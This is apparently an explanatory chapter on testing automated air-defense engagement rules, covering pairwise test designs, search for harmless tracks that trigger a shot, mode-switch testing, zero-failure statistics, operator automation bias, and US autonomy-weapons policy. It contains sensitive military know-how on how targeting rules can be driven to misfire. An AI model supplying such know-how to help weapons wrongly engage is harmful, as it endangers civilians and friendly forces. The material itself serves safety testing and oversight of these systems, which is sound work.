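| Test set | All combinations | Every triple | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airliner: 4 conditions, 3 values each | 81 | 27 | 9 |
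| Friendly jets off their plan: 5 deviations, 4 grades each | 1,024 | 64 | 16 |
| The shootdown conditions: 15, each ordinary or bad | 32,768 | 32 or fewer | 7 |

With ten-minute crewed runs, testing every combination of settings for the friendly jets would take 171 hours, while covering every pair of settings would take 2 hours 40 minutes. A fast simulation can run all 1,024 combinations, so the time saved matters mainly when tests involve people or real equipment.

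The small designs have weaknesses that don't show in the counts. If the system fired only when an airliner was silent, 27 minutes late and flying at 140 meters a second, none of the nine runs would reveal it, and the tester would need the 27-run design. The nine-run design also counts the pair "27 minutes late and 6 km off center" as covered, but that pair appears only in run 3, where the transponder works and rule 1 decides the outcome before either condition is checked. A tester can avoid this second problem by fixing the transponder as silent and building a separate design for the remaining conditions.

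The seven-run design for the shootdown conditions is unsuitable as it stands because each run would contain six or more faults on average. If the system fired, testers could not tell which faults had caused it. The design can still serve as a quick screen if, after any shot, the tester removes the faults one by one until the system holds fire.

### Searching for harmless tracks that trigger a shot

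Pairwise designs only combine values that the tester has chosen, whereas a search program generates new ones. It starts with a harmless flight, makes a small random change to the path, timing or data, and runs the simulation again. If the change brought the flight closer to being shot at, the program keeps it. Otherwise, it tries a different change.

The program needs a measure of how close each test case came to a shot, because a log that records only "shot" or "no shot" doesn't show which changes bring a case closer. For written rules, the measure can be the distance to the nearest unmet condition. A silent, punctual airliner 3 km off the center line is 2 km from losing the protection of rule 2, so the program moves it farther out. For a learned classifier, the measure can be the score for "hostile". Developers therefore have to give testers access to these values, and the contract should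 say so before anyone builds the system.

Without limits, the program will produce absurd flights, such as an airliner flying at 300 meters a second just above the rooftops. The tester has to restrict the program to paths that each type of aircraft can fly and to faults that can occur together, and a controller should review the results.

The next step is to rank the edge cases found by how common they are. If, as before, 1% of airliners have silent transponders and 21.8% leave more than 15 minutes late, and the two are unrelated, about one flight in 460 has both problems. About one in 1.25 million has a silent transponder and is diverting for a medical emergency. The first case deserves attention sooner, even if the second looks more dramatic.

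The tester then injects perhaps 20 of the worst cases into real equipment with a crew. Some shots will not recur, because the real tracker measures position a little differently or the operator refuses to fire. The tester should keep these cases, because if the simulated battery fires and the real one doesn't, one of them is probably close to a limit, and the next software release may push it over.

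#### What a find proves

One harmless track that an aircraft could fly is enough to prove that the rules have a fault if it draws a shot on the real equipment. A search that finds no such track shows only that this program, with this simulation and this amount of computing time, failed to find one. A search also can't give an error rate. If 400 of 10,000 search runs end in a shot, that does not mean the false-hostile rate is 4%, because the program was looking for failures rather than sampling real traffic.

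Written rules can sometimes be checked more thoroughly than search allows. Four short rules have few enough cases that a program can check them all and prove, for example, that no track with a matching Mode 3 reply in the last 60 seconds is ever classified as hostile. The proof covers only the rules, not whether the computer attached the reply to the right track.

A search also can't find problems that its simulation leaves out. *Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005) reports that the MIT physicist Theodore Postol suspected that Patriot batteries placed close together in 2003 had picked up each other's radar signals and created false targets, which the computers then matched with real aircraft. Postol also argued that the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the friendly jets, which would mean their homing was faulty. Neither idea has been officially confirmed.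 A search that simulates a single battery and stops at launch could not have found either problem, so some simulated runs should include neighboring batteries and follow the missile to the end of its flight, with an airliner flying near a real target.

### Every mode, and every switch between modes

The same airliner can be safe in one control mode and not in another. A system with three engagement modes (manual, semi-automatic and automatic) and two identification modes (manual and automatic) has six combinations. If its software also accounts for the three weapons control statuses, there are 18. Changing one setting at a time, a crew can make 90 different switches between these combinations.

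Tests should cover switches between modes as thoroughly as the modes themselves. Suppose the battery recommends firing at the late airliner in semi-automatic mode, and the operator refuses. Ten seconds later a raid warning arrives and the crew switches to automatic. The airliner still meets every condition in rule 4, so the software will fire at it unless the refusal carries over into automatic mode.

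The late airliner is in range and pointing within 10 degrees of the battery for only 39 seconds. A mode switch at a random moment in a 15-minute run would fall in that window about 4% of the time, so it is better to script the switch. In other runs, the tester should restart the computer while the airliner is in the window, then check which mode the system starts in and whether it still has the airliner's label.

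A system can also stay in automatic mode when its crew is no longer monitoring it. In the third Patriot incident of 2003, an American F-16 fired on a battery. According to Government Executive, the crew had left the system on automatic and taken cover, and the radar had wrongly identified the jet as hostile. A scenario can copy this by sending the operators away from their consoles during a missile alert and having a friendly jet arrive before they return.

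The Army's lessons-learned briefing from that year urged "every effort" to avoid "autonomous fire units". Government Executive reported this as advice against automatic operation, but in Army usage the phrase could equally mean batteries cut off from their headquarters. Automatic operation and isolation both occurred in 2003, and they need separate test runs because an isolated battery's crew can still make every decision by hand.

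### How many error-free flights are enough

Testers use boundary tests and searches to find faults. To estimate how often a system would wrongly fire in ordinary traffic, they have to sample that traffic and count the wrongful firings. Everyone hopes for a count of zero, but that result is hard to interpret.

If the true error rate is p and the flights are independent, the chance of seeing no error in n flights is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

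(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n error-free trials, the "rule of three" gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

To show that the error rate is below one in 41,000, the number of coalition sorties in the 2003 Iraq war, a tester needs 3 × 41,000 = 123,000 flights without an error. At the example sector's 1,440 flights a day, that takes 85 days, or less than two days in a simulation running at 50 times real speed. If one error occurs, the tester needs about 194,000 flights in all to support the same claim, which takes 135 days at real speed.

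Even a successful test of this size gives little assurance. If the true rate were exactly one in 41,000, a campaign like the one in 2003 would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful shot. For a 95% chance of none, the rate would have to be about one in 800,000. Showing that takes 2.4 million error-free flights, or more than four and a half years of traffic in the example sector.

#### Why reruns don't count

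Replaying one day's recorded traffic 85 times adds no new information if the software always gives the same output for the same data. The tester still has 1,440 flights, and the bound is one in 480.

Adding fresh radar noise to each replay helps somewhat, but the routes, the weather and the aircraft stay the same. Statisticians handle this with an effective sample size:

effective flights = total flights ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

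Here m is the number of replays of each flight and r is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 85 replays and a correlation of only 0.1, the 122,400 simulated flights provide about as much evidence as 13,000 independent ones, and the bound is one in 4,300. Because r cannot be estimated from a test without errors, the tester has to assume a value and justify it.

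Different flights can also depend on each other. A misaligned launcher misplaces all of them, so for that fault each installation is one independent trial, and an 85-day test on a single installation has a sample size of one. The same applies to software releases, because flights recorded under an earlier version are evidence about that version.

### Should an operator approve every shot?

When automated rules fail on edge cases, keeping a person in charge seems sensible. The Defense Science Board criticized Patriot's largely automatic operation in 2003 and asked for more operator involvement, supported by changes in software, displays and training.

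People working alongside an automatic system tend to go along with it, which researchers call automation bias. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center at Fort Bliss, complained of the Patriot crews' "absolute trust in automation", and Hawley led the study that followed. Hawley didn't put most of the blame on the crews. The designers had automated what they could and left the other tasks to the operators, without working out what those tasks were, whether people could do them or how to train them. Over 25 years the job gradually changed from operating a weapon to supervising a computer, while training and testing stayed much the same.

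One remedy was to move the decision to fire from the two people in a battery's control van to a larger team at battalion headquarters, modeled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. There is some reason to doubt this model, because the Vincennes crew made its mistake in such a center. Hawley noted that the new team would have to show that it understood the situation better and could decide in time, with less than ten seconds available in the Tornado case.

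The argument for automation starts from how little time operators have. CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles launched at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, and argues that human operators cannot process the volume of data or keep the pace that future warfare will demand. That averages 178 objects a day, which a country's air defenses could check by hand if they arrived evenly. They don't, and a battery's workload depends on how many reach it within the same few minutes, which a monthly total can't show. The Defense Science Board itself accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic design.

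A person's approval does not guarantee safety either. People decided to fire at Iran Air 655, Flight 752 and the returning jets in the Gettysburg incident. A useful test would measure how many wrong recommendations a crew rejects and what it gives up by rejecting them.

Suppose that in a series of runs a system recommends firing at 20 harmless aircraft and 200 attackers. The crew rejects 15 of the harmless targets but also ten of the attackers. Each decision takes eight seconds, during which a cruise missile travels 2 km. The crew in this example is useful, and a commander can decide whether sparing 15 harmless aircraft justifies not firing at ten attackers. The tester then repeats the runs with more and more tracks. At some load the crew will approve firing at harmless aircraft and attackers at the same rate. Beyond that load, the crew slows the system without making it safer, and automatic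 operation with tighter rules may be better.

Operators who expect trick recommendations will look for them, so the tester should put some late in long shifts, after hours of correct ones.

Crewed tests also can't establish small error rates. If a crew rejects all 20 recommendations to engage harmless tracks, the upper bound on its miss rate is still 14%. (This uses the exact formula, which is better than 3 ÷ n when n is this small.) A developer therefore can't justify a faulty rule by relying on the operator to catch its errors, unless those errors are so rare that missing one in seven would be acceptable.

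### What the US directive requires

The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons sets testing requirements that apply however the Pentagon buys a weapon. Developers must rigorously check hardware and software, test the system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and analyze unexpected behavior. Changes made after the initial operational test require new tests, using automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible, to confirm that the changes have not weakened critical safety features.

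The directive also requires additional testing of each new or revised "operating state" when the Pentagon's operational test office calls for it, and a change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. Testers should treat engagement modes in much the same way. A fourth mode would add six states to the 18 above.

It sets no numerical limit on errors. The stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, which explicitly does not mean the lowest possible risk. It also doesn't specify how many harmless aircraft a test must contain, so a program could satisfy the wording by including very few.

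Many air defenses are also exempt from the directive's strictest step, which normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the weapon's targeting logic takes account of risks to non-targets. Operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships and other platforms against sudden or saturation attacks don't need this approval, though they still need the testing. The exemption depends on supervision, so it arguably wouldn't cover a battery that a crew in a shelter had left on automatic.

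There is little public evidence of how the review works. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver to the defense committees within 30 days, including the reason, the system and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

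The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. It also gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the danger a hurried update could pose to American and allied forces. Gallego asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' judgment over the use of force. Congress was working on its own rules, and a Senate panel approved some on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

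Other countries are mostly obliged to conduct legal reviews. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would break international law, but it prescribes no test method or error rate. The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of states want lethal autonomous weapons to be regulated internationally or banned.

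Pressure to field counter-drone weapons is rising. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo of 5 November that directs officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such systems as a "risk of inaction". A tester who wants to hold back a system will have a stronger case with a recording of it recommending a shot at a border agency's drone than with a general request for more testing.
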